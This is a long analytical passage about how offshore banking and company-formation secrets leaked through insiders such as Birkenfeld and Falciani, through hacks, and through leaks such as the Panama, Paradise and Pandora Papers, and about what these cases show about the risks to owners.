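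In September 2012, weeks after Birkenfeld left prison, the IRS awarded him $104 million. The award was 26 per cent of the $400 million in tax and interest that UBS had paid, within the range US whistleblower law allows. The law also requires the IRS to refuse an award to anyone convicted of planning and initiating the evasion. Birkenfeld had pleaded guilty to conspiracy, so paying him meant treating him as a participant in a scheme that others had designed. Critics objected that he was being rewarded for reporting tax evasion he had profited from. His lawyers welcomed the message the award sent to working bankers, and a payment of that size probably reached more of them than his prison sentence had.

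### What Falciani copied

Falciani, who has French and Italian nationality, joined HSBC in Monaco in about 2000 and moved to its private bank in Geneva in 2006, where he worked on the client databases and had no clients of his own. HSBC kept names apart from account details so that an employee who saw one set of records would not see the whole, but an engineer reorganising the databases had to work with several sets. Over the following months he copied enough of them for investigators to later link names to accounts. Falciani says he had warned managers about weak security and they ignored him, while HSBC has always described what he did as theft.

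In February 2008 Falciani flew to Lebanon with a colleague, called himself Ruben al-Chidiac and offered client data to banks in Beirut. Swiss prosecutors concluded that he wanted to sell it. Falciani has said he wanted to raise an alarm that would force the Swiss authorities to investigate HSBC. An employee of one of the banks reported the approach, and the warning reached Switzerland, which makes his account possible. But he used a false name and gave a sales presentation, as one would expect of a seller, and that spring he also wrote to foreign tax and intelligence services to offer a client list.

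Swiss police questioned Falciani in December 2008 and let him go home for the night. He left for France, where he had already been in contact with tax investigators. Switzerland asked France to search his family's house near Nice, and in January 2009 French police seized his computers there, which formally put the data in the hands of a French court. The Swiss wanted the files back, but the prosecutor in Nice, Éric de Montgolfier, saw evidence of French tax evasion in them and opened his own inquiry. France eventually sent Switzerland a copy and kept one.

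HSBC was slow to tell clients how much data had been stolen. In December 2009 it said the theft affected fewer than ten clients, and in March 2010 it raised the number to about 24,000. The files journalists later obtained concerned more than 100,000 clients. A client who relied on the bank's first statement would have thought he was almost certainly safe, although French officials had already held the records for nearly a year.

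### The Lagarde list

In 2010 France began passing names to other governments. The Greek part became known as the Lagarde list, after Christine Lagarde, then the French finance minister, and people now often use the name for all of the HSBC data. Because France shared the names through official channels, the countries receiving them, unlike the buyers of Kieber's discs, did not have to deal with a thief.

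The Greek finance minister, George Papaconstantinou, received a disc with about 2,000 names in autumn 2010, while his government was cutting wages and pensions during a debt crisis. Greece made almost no use of it for two years. The original disc went missing, and his successor received a copy on a memory stick. In October 2012 the journalist Kostas Vaxevanis published the names in his magazine, *Hot Doc*. Police arrested him the next day for breach of privacy, and a court acquitted him within the week.

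Greece then asked France for a fresh copy, which included three of Papaconstantinou's relatives who were missing from the version in Athens. He denied removing them. In 2015 a special court convicted him of tampering with a document, gave him a suspended one-year sentence and acquitted him of the more serious charge.

Other countries acted sooner but quietly. Spain wrote to several hundred taxpayers in 2010 and invited them to correct their returns, and the family of Emilio Botín, the chairman of Santander, paid about €200 million. Britain also received its names in 2010, and by February 2015 its tax authority had collected about £135 million from people on the list and prosecuted one of them. British officials defended this as the cheapest way to recover the tax. Because only one person was prosecuted, nearly all of the names stayed out of court, and neighbours and business partners did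 not learn about the accounts.

ICIJ and its partners published Swiss Leaks on 8 February 2015, based on files that *Le Monde* had obtained. They named only selected clients. Most of the clients named that day had accounts that at least one government had known about for six years.

Officials in different offices can learn an owner's name at different times. The French authorities had British clients' names in January 2009, but the British tax authority did not receive them until 2010. In Greece, the finance minister had received clients' names, but the inspectors who might have sent tax bills had not started work. An owner whose name is known to officials can therefore keep the benefits of secrecy for years if those officials are slow, overworked or unwilling to act.

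### Falciani's conviction and HSBC's settlements

Spanish police arrested Falciani in Barcelona in July 2012 on a Swiss warrant. He spent more than five months in custody and helped Spanish investigators with the data. In May 2013 Spain's National Court refused to extradite him, mainly because what he had done was not a crime under Spanish law. Switzerland tried him in absentia, and in November 2015 its Federal Criminal Court sentenced him to five years in prison for aggravated economic espionage. Spain arrested him again in 2018, and the National Court again refused to extradite him.

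HSBC settled with one country at a time. It paid Geneva 40 million Swiss francs in June 2015 to end a money-laundering investigation, and France €300 million in 2017. It paid Belgium almost €300 million in 2019 and the United States $192 million late that year, some 12 years after Falciani copied the files. UBS had settled with the US Justice Department less than two years after Birkenfeld first met its officials. The American authorities were pursuing one bank and could threaten it directly, while each country using the HSBC files first found its own taxpayers in them.

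### Motive, access and risk

Neither man acted purely from conscience or purely for money. Birkenfeld complained inside UBS in 2005, before the American law rewarding whistleblowers existed, but he went to the authorities within months of it passing and after a quarrel over his bonus. Falciani tried to find buyers in Beirut for HSBC's client data, although France says it paid him nothing.

By Birkenfeld's figures, 80 to 85 UBS bankers did the same work he did, and others in the legal and compliance departments knew about it. The business ran from at least 2000 to 2007, so the bankers worked roughly 600 years between them, and only one is known to have informed. At that rate, a client whose secret depended on a single banker would have had little to fear. But the UBS clients depended on the silence of all 80 or more, because a report from any of them could start the legal pressure that opened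 the files. This is only one case, and somebody did inform in it, so the rate across all private banks was probably lower.

Falciani's position was less common than Birkenfeld's, since few employees can access a whole client database. The number of HSBC technicians who could have copied the same records is not public, but a leak required only one of them and did not depend on a court ordering the bank to produce the remaining records.

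Both men risked prison in Switzerland for breaking its secrecy laws, and Falciani still faces a sentence there. Birkenfeld had also broken the laws of the United States, his own country and the one he informed. Falciani could seek protection from governments that valued his data more than Swiss goodwill. He found two, though one imprisoned him for months before it decided to protect him.

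## Mossack Fonseca and the Panama Papers

Kieber, Birkenfeld and Falciani dealt with governments, and their names are public. The person who leaked Mossack Fonseca's files went to a newspaper, called himself John Doe and is still anonymous ten years after the files became the Panama Papers. His leak also covered far more, because Mossack Fonseca formed companies for the clients of thousands of banks and law firms, while Kieber and Falciani each copied the records of a single bank.

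### A wholesaler of companies

Jürgen Mossack, a German-born lawyer, and Ramón Fonseca, a Panamanian, ran the firm. Before the leak, VICE traced it back to 1977 and reported that it worked with affiliated offices in 44 countries. It mainly sold shell companies. Obermaier and Obermayer (2024), the two German journalists who received the files, report in *The Panama Papers* that it sold more than 200,000 companies over its lifetime.

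Mossack Fonseca received orders through some 14,000 intermediaries, including banks, law firms and accountants. If the Madrid surgeon's banker had used the firm, it would have billed him, and she might never have heard its name. According to VICE News, the places the firm used most were the British Virgin Islands, Panama, the Bahamas, Seychelles and Niue, an island in the South Pacific.

Fonseca denied that his firm was responsible for what clients did with their companies. The firm treated the bank or lawyer who placed the order as its client, which made it easier to sell companies in bulk but meant that the firm did not know who owned many of them.

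Each sale opened a file that could grow for decades. A company needs an agent for as long as it exists, and every new director, share transfer, power of attorney or bank account can produce paperwork for the agent to prepare, sign or store. VICE found that Mossack Fonseca was the agent for one company, Drex, from July 2000 to late 2011. The leaked files run from 1977 to the end of 2015 and cover 214,488 entities, according to *Malpractices in the offshore industry are exposed*, by the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa. The entities were in 21 jurisdictions and were linked to people in more than 200 countries, but one firm administered them and kept the records.

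Before the leak, outsiders who wanted Mossack Fonseca's records had to fight the firm for them case by case. ICIJ's *Panamanian Law Firm Is Gatekeeper To Vast Flow of Murky Offshore Secrets* (2016) describes a subpoena in a Las Vegas court case about 123 Nevada companies. Court papers said that a crony of Argentina's former president had used the companies to steal from government contracts. Mossack Fonseca did not want to hand over the details. Even if it had, the other side would have learned nothing about the firm's other clients.

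### John Doe and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*

In early 2015, Bastian Obermayer and Frederik Obermaier, reporters at the Munich daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, received a message: "Hello. This is John Doe. Interested in data? I'm happy to share." The first gigabytes arrived within weeks, and over the following months the total grew to 11.5 million documents, or 2.6 terabytes.

Because John Doe sent the data in stages, the reporters could test the early batches before they committed themselves, and he could see whether they protected him before he sent the rest. Obermaier and Obermayer recall that he wanted them to publish quickly. They needed to ask enough questions to authenticate the papers without driving him to other journalists. They kept the files on encrypted computers with no connection to the internet.

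The archive was too large and too international for one newspaper, so the reporters shared it with ICIJ. By publication, more than 370 journalists from 76 countries were working on it (ICIJ, 2016). Everyone who joined had to encrypt messages and keep the work secret from outsiders, and nobody was to involve a government body before the team was ready to publish. Because of that last rule, most owners' names reached the public no later than they reached the tax authorities. With the LGT and HSBC files, officials had known for years before the newspapers did.

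Several hundred people kept the leak secret for about a year, and the firm noticed nothing for most of that time. ICIJ reports that employees discovered on 9 March 2016 that someone had copied the files. On 28 March the Kremlin's spokesman, who had received the reporters' questions, publicly accused them of preparing an "information attack" on Vladimir Putin. The first stories appeared on 3 April. If the firm had warned a client on the day it discovered the copying, he would have had 25 days to report himself or move his money, compared with the five years that LGT's clients would have had.

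### Insider or intruder

Mossack Fonseca said that outsiders had hacked it and that no employee was responsible. Security specialists who examined its public systems reported that some of the software was years out of date and had known weaknesses. These weaknesses made a break-in possible but aren't evidence that one happened, and poor security would also have helped a dishonest employee. The firm also had a commercial reason to prefer the hacking explanation, because clients would find it harder to trust a firm whose own staff had leaked their files.

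In June 2016 the Geneva authorities arrested an IT employee at the firm's office there on suspicion of removing data, and later released him. Nobody has publicly shown that he was John Doe or had anything to do with the files that reached Munich.

John Doe's public statements leave open whether he ever worked for the firm. About four weeks after publication he released a manifesto, in which he denied ever having worked for a government or an intelligence agency. He did not speak publicly again until July 2022, when he gave Obermaier and Obermayer an interview for *Der Spiegel*. *Panama Papers Whistleblower Speaks Out* (2022), from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, presents the interview as a warning about offshore companies' part in Russia's war. ICIJ reports that he told the interviewers the Russian government wanted him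 dead. That would explain why he keeps his identity secret, whether he was an insider or an intruder.

The dates of the files are better evidence. John Doe first contacted the newspaper in early 2015, but the archive includes papers from the end of that year, so he or somebody supplying him must have gone on taking files for months. Kieber, by contrast, had copied LGT's tapes before he wrote to the prince. Either an employee with wide access or an undetected intruder could have kept taking Mossack Fonseca's files for that long.

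Files from the firm continued to leak after March 2016, when it already knew that its files had been copied. Re:Baltica's *Inside the fall of Mossack Fonseca* describes a second set of documents, dated from early 2016 to the end of 2017, which also went to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. This set may have come from an insider, since a firm that has just discovered a theft would presumably repair its systems. It may also have come from someone outside the firm, since it includes criminal case files that outside lawyers and officials would have had.

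Someone copied the firm's files over a long period and gave them to two reporters. It is not known who the source was, whether they had help or how they got access. So although the Panama Papers are among the largest offshore leaks, they can't be counted as evidence of how often insiders leak or how often intruders succeed.

### The companies in Sergei Roldugin's name

Sergei Roldugin, a Russian cellist, has been a close friend of Putin since the 1970s and is godfather to Putin's elder daughter. In 2014 he told *The New York Times* that he was not a businessman and did not have millions. ICIJ's online database entry *Vladimir Putin* lists Roldugin as an owner of three offshore companies.

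The orders for these companies came from Bank Rossiya in St Petersburg, whose chairman, Yury Kovalchuk, was an old associate of Putin. According to ICIJ's *All Putin's Men* (2016), the bank's employees created the companies, decided whom to name as their owners and directed the transactions. A Swiss law firm, Dietrich Baumgartner & Partners, helped with the paperwork, and Mossack Fonseca regarded that firm as its client. Mossack Fonseca registered some of the companies and, for at least one of them, supplied nominee directors in Panama to sign the contracts.

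OCCRP's *The Secret Caretaker* (2016) describes deals made by two of the companies. Roldugin owned Sonnette Overseas, in the British Virgin Islands, from 2007 to 2012. In July 2007 it borrowed $6 million from a company connected to the steel magnate Alexei Mordashov, and about a month later the lender gave up the debt for $1. Mordashov declined to discuss the deals. In 2010 Roldugin's other company, International Media Overseas in Panama, signed a contract to buy shares in the state oil company Rosneft. On the same day it signed a second contract that cancelled the first and entitled it to $750,000. In another deal it acquired the right to collect a $200 million loan, again for $1. Experts who saw such papers thought many of the deals had never taken place and that the contracts existed to explain payments made for other reasons.

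Most of the network's money went through a third company, Sandalwood Continental. ICIJ and its partners estimate that about $2 billion passed through the network between 2008 and 2013. In September 2009 a Bank Rossiya manager wanted Sandalwood's nominee directors to approve a $103 million transaction. Sandalwood had borrowed the money from RCB, a Russian-controlled bank in Cyprus, and was lending it straight on to another company. A compliance officer at Mossack Fonseca questioned the size of the deal. Jürgen Mossack wrote to colleagues that it was "delicate" and might involve payments of questionable origin.

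The manager answered with a tax explanation, a repayment schedule and a letter promising to cover the firm against any claims. A lawyer in Mossack Fonseca's Liechtenstein office advised going ahead, partly because a well-known Swiss law firm was acting as intermediary between them and the bank, though the Swiss firm's involvement did not show whose money it was. Mossack Fonseca then charged $2,030 for its part in the paperwork. ICIJ found no other occasion in the files when Mossack Fonseca had objected.

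The private documents went further than a corporate register, though they did not all name the same person.

| Document | Who held it | Whom it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about the $103 million loan | Mossack Fonseca | the Bank Rossiya manager who gave the instructions |
| RCB account form for Sandalwood Continental | copy at Mossack Fonseca | Oleg Gordin, as owner |
| Gazprombank application for International Media Overseas, 2014 | copy at Mossack Fonseca | Roldugin, as owner with no political connections |
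| Form A, the Swiss banks' declaration of beneficial ownership, 2014 | Gazprombank, Zurich | Roldugin, as beneficial owner |

Gordin was a small businessman who, according to the RCB form, had a background in "law enforcement agencies". He also held power of attorney over some of the bank accounts of companies that the cellist Roldugin owned on paper. Putin's name does not appear in the files.

Several details suggest that Roldugin was himself a nominee. A Bank Rossiya manager complained to Mossack Fonseca that it was hard to get him to sign documents, which would be unusual if he were the real owner. Later another man took over as owner of the company that had held rights over the truck maker Kamaz. When reporters found Roldugin after a concert, he said he had been connected with the business "before Perestroika" and that some of the money subsidised the St Petersburg music school he directs.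 Most of the transactions reporters asked him about dated from 2006 to 2009.

Gazprombank's Swiss subsidiary in Zurich had reason to doubt that Roldugin was the real owner of two client companies long before the leak. It opened accounts in 2014 for the companies, which The Insider's *Four bankers guilty of aiding "Putin's purse" Roldugin convicted in Zurich* identifies as International Media Overseas and Med Media Network. According to CDBF's *Lack of due diligence in financial transactions*, a Swiss legal commentary, the bank had put Roldugin on its list of politically connected clients by September 2014, contrary to the application. In October a member of its risk committee asked for a higher risk rating, and in November 2015 the committee voted to keep him as a client. The bank reported the accounts to the Swiss authorities only in April 2016, after the press coverage. Mossack Fonseca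 filed its own suspicious activity report on Sonnette Overseas that same month, according to Belsat's *Panama authorities probing into activities of Putin's close friend's company*.

Four of the bankers were convicted of failing to check who owned the money. CNN (2023) quotes the trial judge, Sebastian Aeppli, as saying it was proven "without doubt" that Roldugin could not be the beneficial owner, though the judge could not establish who was. Switzerland's highest court upheld the convictions in April 2026 but was more cautious about ownership. According to the court's press release, Bundesgericht's *Mangelnde Abklärungen zur Kontenberechtigung von russischem Cellisten* (2026), the true owner remained unclear because the bankers had not made proper checks. The bankers knew, for example, that Roldugin had bought his shares in one of the companies with a loan, which could mean he was a front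 for someone else.

The court also held that prosecutors did not have to identify the real owner. A banker is guilty if his carelessness leaves the owner's identity in doubt, unless the person named on the form turns out to be the real owner. The Swiss courts could therefore convict without deciding whether the money was Putin's.

Karen Dawisha, an American political scientist who studied Putin's circle, told ICIJ that the network could not have existed without his knowledge and support. She argued that a president who can take what he wants does not need a written contract. The Kremlin's spokesman dismissed the reporting as fabrication. The money may instead have belonged to a group. In the 1990s Putin and several of Bank Rossiya's owners had houses in a lakeside cooperative called Ozero, where any member could pay into or draw on a common bank account. If the offshore network worked the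 same way, no single name on Form A would have been correct.

Roldugin's link to Sonnette stayed hidden from the public for about nine years, from 2007 to 2016. If he held the company for somebody else, that person's ownership has remained secret for almost twenty years.

The files also leave out much of the network's later history, because in 2012 Sandalwood transferred dozens of loans to Ove Financial, a company that used a different Panamanian provider, Morgan & Morgan. Ove paid $1 each or nothing for the loans, some of which were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It banked in Luxembourg, and OCCRP's reporters could not find out who was behind it. At the time, Cyprus's banks were in trouble, and Bank Rossiya's managers had complained of slow service at Mossack Fonseca. The transfer did not remove the records that Mossack Fonseca already had.

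### Why one breach exposed so many owners

Most of the people in the archive had no connection to one another beyond using Mossack Fonseca, which in many cases a banker or lawyer had chosen for them. ICIJ (2016) found drug traffickers, tax evaders and people who had run Ponzi schemes there, along with the film star Jackie Chan, who had at least six companies. It found no evidence that he used them improperly.

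Registering companies in several countries did not protect an owner if one firm administered them all. Sonnette was in the British Virgin Islands and International Media Overseas was in Panama, and the same leak exposed both. An owner could limit the damage from any one breach by dividing his companies among several providers, but his name would then be in more firms' files, any of which could leak.

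Concentrating companies with one provider means that many are exposed at once, but it doesn't by itself increase each owner's risk, so the size of the Panama Papers doesn't show that using a large provider is riskier than using a small one. Suppose that 1,000 small providers shared Mossack Fonseca's 214,488 companies equally, and that each had a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its whole archive. On average, ten would do so every year, exposing about 2,145 companies. A single large provider with the same 1 per cent chance would expose all 214,488 companies about once a century, which gives the same yearly average. Each owner's risk would be 1 per cent a year in both cases.

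A large archive is probably more likely to leak, though, because it is more valuable to whoever takes it and more people work with it. It also attracts attention because of the firm's worst clients. VICE had written about Mossack Fonseca before the leak because of a company it linked to Rami Makhlouf, a cousin of the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad. The owner of an unremarkable holding company in the same archive had no say in whether the firm kept Makhlouf as a client. A large firm can afford better security than a small one, but the reports of outdated software suggest that Mossack Fonseca had not bought it.

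The size of a leaked archive also affects how closely reporters read it. Newsrooms in 76 countries could justify a year's work on the Mossack Fonseca files because the files held stories for readers in each country. If the files of an agent with 200 companies leaked, few reporters would read them closely, and many of the companies' owners might remain unknown. A single archive also lets reporters compare companies. Sonnette's file alone would have shown only a cellist with a forgiven loan. OCCRP could tell that the companies in the Roldugin network worked together because documents for different parts of the network often reached Mossack Fonseca in one bundle and many contracts carried the same date.

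An owner's precautions could work well against everyone except his provider. In the spring of 2009, the United States sanctioned several shell companies of Li Fangwei, a Chinese arms dealer also known as Karl Lee. One of them was Wealthy Ocean Enterprises, registered in Seychelles. Obermaier and Obermayer found in the files that Mossack Fonseca had received a request in 2007 to rename it ABC Metallurgy, so the United States had blacklisted a name that the company had given up about a year and a half before. Mossack Fonseca, however, needed both names to carry out the change, and it kept the request.

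The firm gave some of its clients cover names, such as "Harry Potter" and "Winnie the Pooh". These protected a client only if nothing else in the archive connected him to the name, and the archive also held passport scans and bank forms. According to ICIJ, recordings and witnesses show that Putin's associates were more careful, using pseudonyms for him or pointing at the sky when they discussed his finances, even in private. If he was the owner behind Roldugin, that habit protected him better than any of the companies did, because a leak from Mossack Fonseca could not expose a name the firm had never received.

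## Appleby, the Pandora Papers firms and other providers whose records escaped

Mossack Fonseca is one of about 25 offshore providers whose client files have reached journalists or the public since 2013. Neither the firms nor the journalists have explained how most of these files got out. The main exception is Appleby, a law firm founded in Bermuda. It said a hacker had broken into its server, and it sued the BBC and the Guardian for using the documents.

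### A hard drive in the post

The Offshore Leaks files of 2013 came from Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust. They reached ICIJ through Gerard Ryle, an Australian reporter who had spent three years investigating Firepower, a company that sold a fake fuel additive. According to ICIJ's account, carried by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, that work led to a hard drive arriving in the mail. Melbourne Press Club's *Gerard Ryle in conversation with Bill Birnbauer* dates the "mysterious package" to 2011. Computer Weekly's *Big data journalism exposes offshore tax dodgers* says instead that "sources gave" Ryle the drive. The accounts could both be true if the sources posted it, but they differ on whether Ryle knew who the sources were.

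The files cover nearly 30 years. According to The Irish Times' *Making sense of 260 gigbytes of data*, the drive held two million emails and four large databases, with details of more than 122,000 companies and trusts and nearly 12,000 intermediaries. ICIJ has not said who copied the files or how. Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust were separate firms, and an employee of one would not normally have had access to the other's databases, so a single insider is an unlikely source for the whole drive unless that person worked for a contractor that served both. Two insiders, an intruder, or someone who had collected files from several people are more plausible sources.

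The Bahamas Leaks of 2016 came from the government's corporate registry and covered companies registered between 1990 and early 2016. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* received the files and has not named its source. An official or an intruder could have copied them. An outsider could also have copied them without special access, if the registry's public search let people look up companies one after another.

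### Appleby's account of a hack

About half of the 13.4 million files in the Paradise Papers of 2017 came from Appleby. *Appleby Global Group LLC v British Broadcasting Corporation & Anor* (Rose, 2018), a judgment from an early stage of the firm's lawsuit, summarises Appleby's account of the breach. In May 2016 Appleby discovered that someone had accessed the server where the whole group kept its emails and documents. Forensic investigators concluded that one or more people had had access since November 2015. About 6.8 million Appleby documents, dating from the 1950s to 2016, later reached the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

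The Register's *Paradise Papers were not an inside job, says leaky offshore law firm* (2017) reports that Appleby admitted the breach only after ICIJ had sent it questions. In October 2017 the firm confirmed a "data security incident last year", as quoted in Bernews' *Appleby* (2017). After the stories appeared, it said that it had suffered an illegal hack, not a leak, and that no one who worked there was responsible.

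Two things support this account. If the firm's dates are right, it found the intrusion about 17 months before it had any bad publicity to explain. The files also end in 2016, the year the intruder's access ended.

But Appleby's statement, quoted in The Global Legal Post's *Appleby fights back after intense media coverage of data hack*, said the investigators had found "no definitive evidence that any data had left our systems". They had established that someone got in, but not that this person took the files. An employee who copied the archive in the same months could have given the journalists the same documents, so Appleby's assurance about its staff is weaker than it sounds. An intruder with six months' access is still the simplest explanation, and nobody has published evidence for another.

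In December 2017 Appleby, one of the world's largest offshore law firms, sued the BBC and the Guardian for breach of confidence. It asked for damages, a permanent injunction and the return of all its documents. It didn't accuse either of them of hacking, or of knowing who the hacker was. Appleby (2018) said that its main aim was to learn which documents the hackers had stolen, so that it could tell its clients. When it sued, about 20 months after discovering the intrusion, the firm could have given clients a general warning but could not have told any of them whether their papers were among the several million taken.

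Appleby settled with the BBC and the Guardian in May 2018. ICIJ's *Paradise Papers* (2018) reports that the BBC and the Guardian explained which documents might have supported their stories, and that the joint statement did not mention any payment of damages. The parties also agreed that most of the documents of interest were not legally privileged, because they came from a trust and company administration business that Appleby no longer owned.

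Because the case settled, no court tested whether there had been a hack or who was behind it. Before the settlement, lawyers were already repeating the firm's version as fact. For example, *The Duty to Hack, Steal and Betray Confidences* (Wragg, 2018), a comment on the case, describes the 6.8 million documents as stolen without attributing the claim to Appleby.

A break-in at Appleby would also leave unexplained about 6.6 million of the Paradise Papers, which came from Asiaciti, a provider based in Singapore, and from corporate registries in 19 jurisdictions. None of these kept their records on Appleby's server. ICIJ says the whole collection spans 1950 to 2016. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which received all of it, has not said whether the material came from one person or several.

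### Fourteen providers, one source

The Pandora Papers of 2021 came from 14 providers. Some files go back to the 1970s, though most date from 1996 to 2020. According to NZ Herald, one anonymous source passed them to ICIJ in several batches over months. ICIJ has never described how the source obtained them.

The firms haven't described the leaks either. Trident Trust, one of the two largest sources of files, declined to answer detailed questions from the *Miami Herald* on the record and threatened to sue. The *Herald* printed the statement Trident sent instead, which said that the firm was regulated, cooperated with the authorities and did not discuss its clients. A provider has good reason to stay silent, because confirming that the documents are real would also confirm who its clients are.

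*What do the Pandora Papers herald in 2022 and beyond*, an article in the offshore trade journal IFC Review, calls the Pandora leak "data theft" and the Panama and Paradise Papers "hacks". But the journalists who received the Panama Papers call their source a whistleblower.

Whoever approached ICIJ was probably not just an employee who had copied his own firm's archive, because the files came from 14 competing providers spread from the Caribbean to the South China Sea. The source might have broken into several firms, worked for a company that stored their data or supplied their software, or gathered files that other people had taken. Asiaciti's files appear in both the Paradise and the Pandora Papers, so the firm may have lost its data twice, or one theft may have supplied both collections.

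The Pandora Papers also show that dividing companies among several providers can fail to protect an owner, since 14 providers' archives came out together. If the files leaked from a supplier the providers shared, an owner could have avoided the risk only by knowing about that supplier. Changing providers after a leak did not always help either. The *Miami Herald* reported that some forms in Trident's leaked files listed the Panama Papers as the client's reason for leaving Mossack Fonseca.

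### The leaks from Cyprus

Cyprus Confidential, published in November 2023, combined more than 3.6 million files from seven leaks. Six were from firms in Cyprus: DJC Accountants, ConnectedSky, Cypcodirect, MeritServus, MeritKapital, and Kallias & Associates. The seventh was from Dataset SIA, a Latvian company that sells Cypriot registry documents through a website. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is Cyprus Confidential* (2023) dates the files from 1995 to 2022, with most from 2014 onwards.

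ICIJ's *What is the Cyprus Confidential investigation?* is unusually specific about who received which files. Paper Trail Media, a German reporting group founded by Obermaier and Obermayer, obtained those of Cypcodirect, ConnectedSky and the Latvian website. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit that publishes leaked data, received the files of DJC, MeritServus and MeritKapital. Both groups obtained Kallias records. This doesn't show how the files left the firms, because Distributed Denial of Secrets takes material from both hackers and insiders. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would have given either a disaffected employee or a politically minded hacker a motive, because many of the firms' clients were rich Russians.

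The Cypriot files also differ from earlier leaks in who can read them. ICIJ keeps its raw documents private, but Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), in its *Release*, invites anyone to download the DJC and Kallias files, though it restricts access to the MeritServus and MeritKapital data. Any tax inspector, creditor or former spouse can therefore search the files for a DJC client, even if no reporter has written about him.

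### Cayman National and the Liechtenstein register

The evidence of an intrusion is much stronger for Cayman National, a banking group whose Isle of Man subsidiaries ran bank accounts and administered companies and trusts. In November 2019 Distributed Denial of Secrets published about two terabytes of the subsidiaries' files. A hacker using the name Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility and described the attack in a manifesto. The hacker had earlier claimed break-ins at two makers of surveillance software. By the manifesto's account, the hacker broke in and stole both money and data in 2016. Cayman National confirmed that its Isle of Man bank had been hacked. The published files included a report by consultants the bank hired in 2016 to investigate the fraudulent transfers.

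The intruder and the bank gave the same account of the leak, and a document written three years before publication supports it. No other provider leak has such good evidence of how the records got out. Someone outside the bank had held its clients' names for more than three years before they became public.

Since Cyprus Confidential, the main new leaks have come from banks and one government register. An intruder got into Liechtenstein's register of beneficial owners overnight on 29 July 2026, according to Associated Press' *Someone broke into Liechtenstein’s secret wealth haven list overnight* (2026). The government noticed the next day and confirmed the attack within days. Associated Press gives a figure of some 31,000 people, but Deloitte says the intruder copied data on about 31,000 companies, foundations and trusts. That is roughly ten times the number of entities LGT's trust office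 managed when Kieber took its tapes. The records gave each owner's name, date of birth, nationality and country of residence, but no addresses or financial details.

*Your Offshore Trust Is on a Stolen List. Now What?*, a marketing page by Dilendorf, a law firm that sells advice to trust owners, summarises the Liechtenstein government's findings about the break-in. The intruder got in through a flaw in the system's access controls and copied data that included structures that had already closed. The government had not reported that anyone had published the names, and its officials already had them, so the break-in has so far exposed the owners only to the thief, who can still use the names for fraud or blackmail.

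### Why the count of routes is unreliable

Sources have reasons to mislead people about how the records got out. Hacking is a crime in most countries, and a hacker will get more sympathy, and perhaps some legal protection, if people think he is a whistleblower. An insider may want people to believe that a stranger broke in, because otherwise the firm will look for him among the few people who had his access. Journalists usually say nothing about how the records got out, whether the source is a hacker or an insider, because any detail would help the firm find him.

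A firm that reports a hack can reassure clients about its staff, as Mossack Fonseca tried to do, and present itself as the victim of a crime. That can help if it goes to court to get the documents back. But reporting a hack also invites questions from regulators about weak security, which may be why some firms prefer to say nothing. A firm may also sincerely believe that a hack was responsible, even if its own investigators could not link it to the missing files.

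The table sorts the leaks by the best available account of each. It counts each collection as one leak but lists Appleby separately from the rest of the Paradise Papers.

| Leak | Route | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LGT, 2008 | insider | Kieber's own statements and court records |
| Liechtensteinische Landesbank, 2008 | insider | the bank's admission |
| UBS, 2008 | insider | Birkenfeld's testimony |
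| Credit Suisse data sold to North Rhine-Westphalia | insider | conviction of a former employee |
| HSBC, 2015 | insider | Falciani's conviction |
| Deutsche Bank, 2026 | insider | claim that whistleblowers supplied the files |
| Appleby, 2017 | intruder | the firm's account |
| Cayman National, 2019 | intruder | the hacker and the company agree |
| Liechtenstein ownership register, 2026 | intruder | the government's account |
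| Offshore Leaks, 2013 | unknown | no account of how the files left |
| Panama Papers, 2016 | unknown | the firm and the journalists disagree |
| Mossack Fonseca, second set | unknown | no account of how the files left |
| Bahamas Leaks, 2016 | unknown | no account of how the files left |
| Asiaciti and registries, 2017 | unknown | no account of how the files left |
| Pandora Papers, 2021 | unknown | ICIJ does not comment |
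| Cyprus Confidential, 2023 | unknown | only the recipients are known |
| ICBC, 2026 | unknown | no account of how the files left |

The route by which the records escaped is unknown for eight of the 17 leaks, or for 14 of 23 if the seven Cypriot leaks are counted separately. Of the roughly 25 providers, only Cayman National has a confirmed route, and only Appleby has a claimed route that is plausible.

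Six of the 17 leaks came from insiders and three from intruders, and the route of the other eight is unknown. The insiders' share could therefore be anywhere between 35 and 82 per cent, which is too wide a range to show that they are the main danger to secrecy. The known cases are also a poor guide to the unknown ones, because investigators or courts identified the insiders who dealt with governments, while sources who went to journalists could stay anonymous whether they were insiders or not. All six insider cases involve banks or a bank's trust company, and nobody has publicly traced the leak of an independent provider's archive to one of its employees.

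Knowing whether employees or intruders were the main danger would change which provider an owner chose. A firm with as few employees as possible would reduce the risk from employees, but very small firms often can't afford good computer security to keep intruders out.

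## Two hidden fortunes found without a data leak: the Wylys and Robert Brockman

An owner who trusts no provider, large or small, can set up a trust company with no other clients. Prosecutors say Robert Brockman, a Texas software billionaire, did this in Bermuda. Sam and Charles Wyly, billionaire brothers from Dallas, hired outside firms in the Isle of Man, but regulators say the brothers let each firm see only its own part of a deal. American investigators uncovered both fortunes with subpoenas, a search warrant and witnesses. There is no sign that a leaked archive helped them, so the two cases can be used to check what the leaks suggest about how long secrets last and how they end.

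### The Wylys' trusts in the Isle of Man

The Wyly brothers sat on the boards of four public companies, including the arts-and-crafts chain Michaels Stores. American law requires directors to report changes in their shareholdings. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, sued the brothers for hiding theirs. *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Wyly* (Scheindlin, 2011), an early ruling in the lawsuit, summarises the SEC's claim that the brothers set up 17 Isle of Man trusts for themselves and their families between March 1992 and January 1996. The SEC claimed that the trusts and their companies then traded in the shares of the four public companies.

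On paper, independent trustees decided when to buy and sell, so the Wyly brothers reported nothing. The SEC argued that the trustees did what the brothers wanted. The trusts' beneficiaries were the Wylys and their relatives, so a trustee's file would have connected the family to the money. But investigators also had to prove that the Wylys were in control, and a list of names was not enough to prove that.

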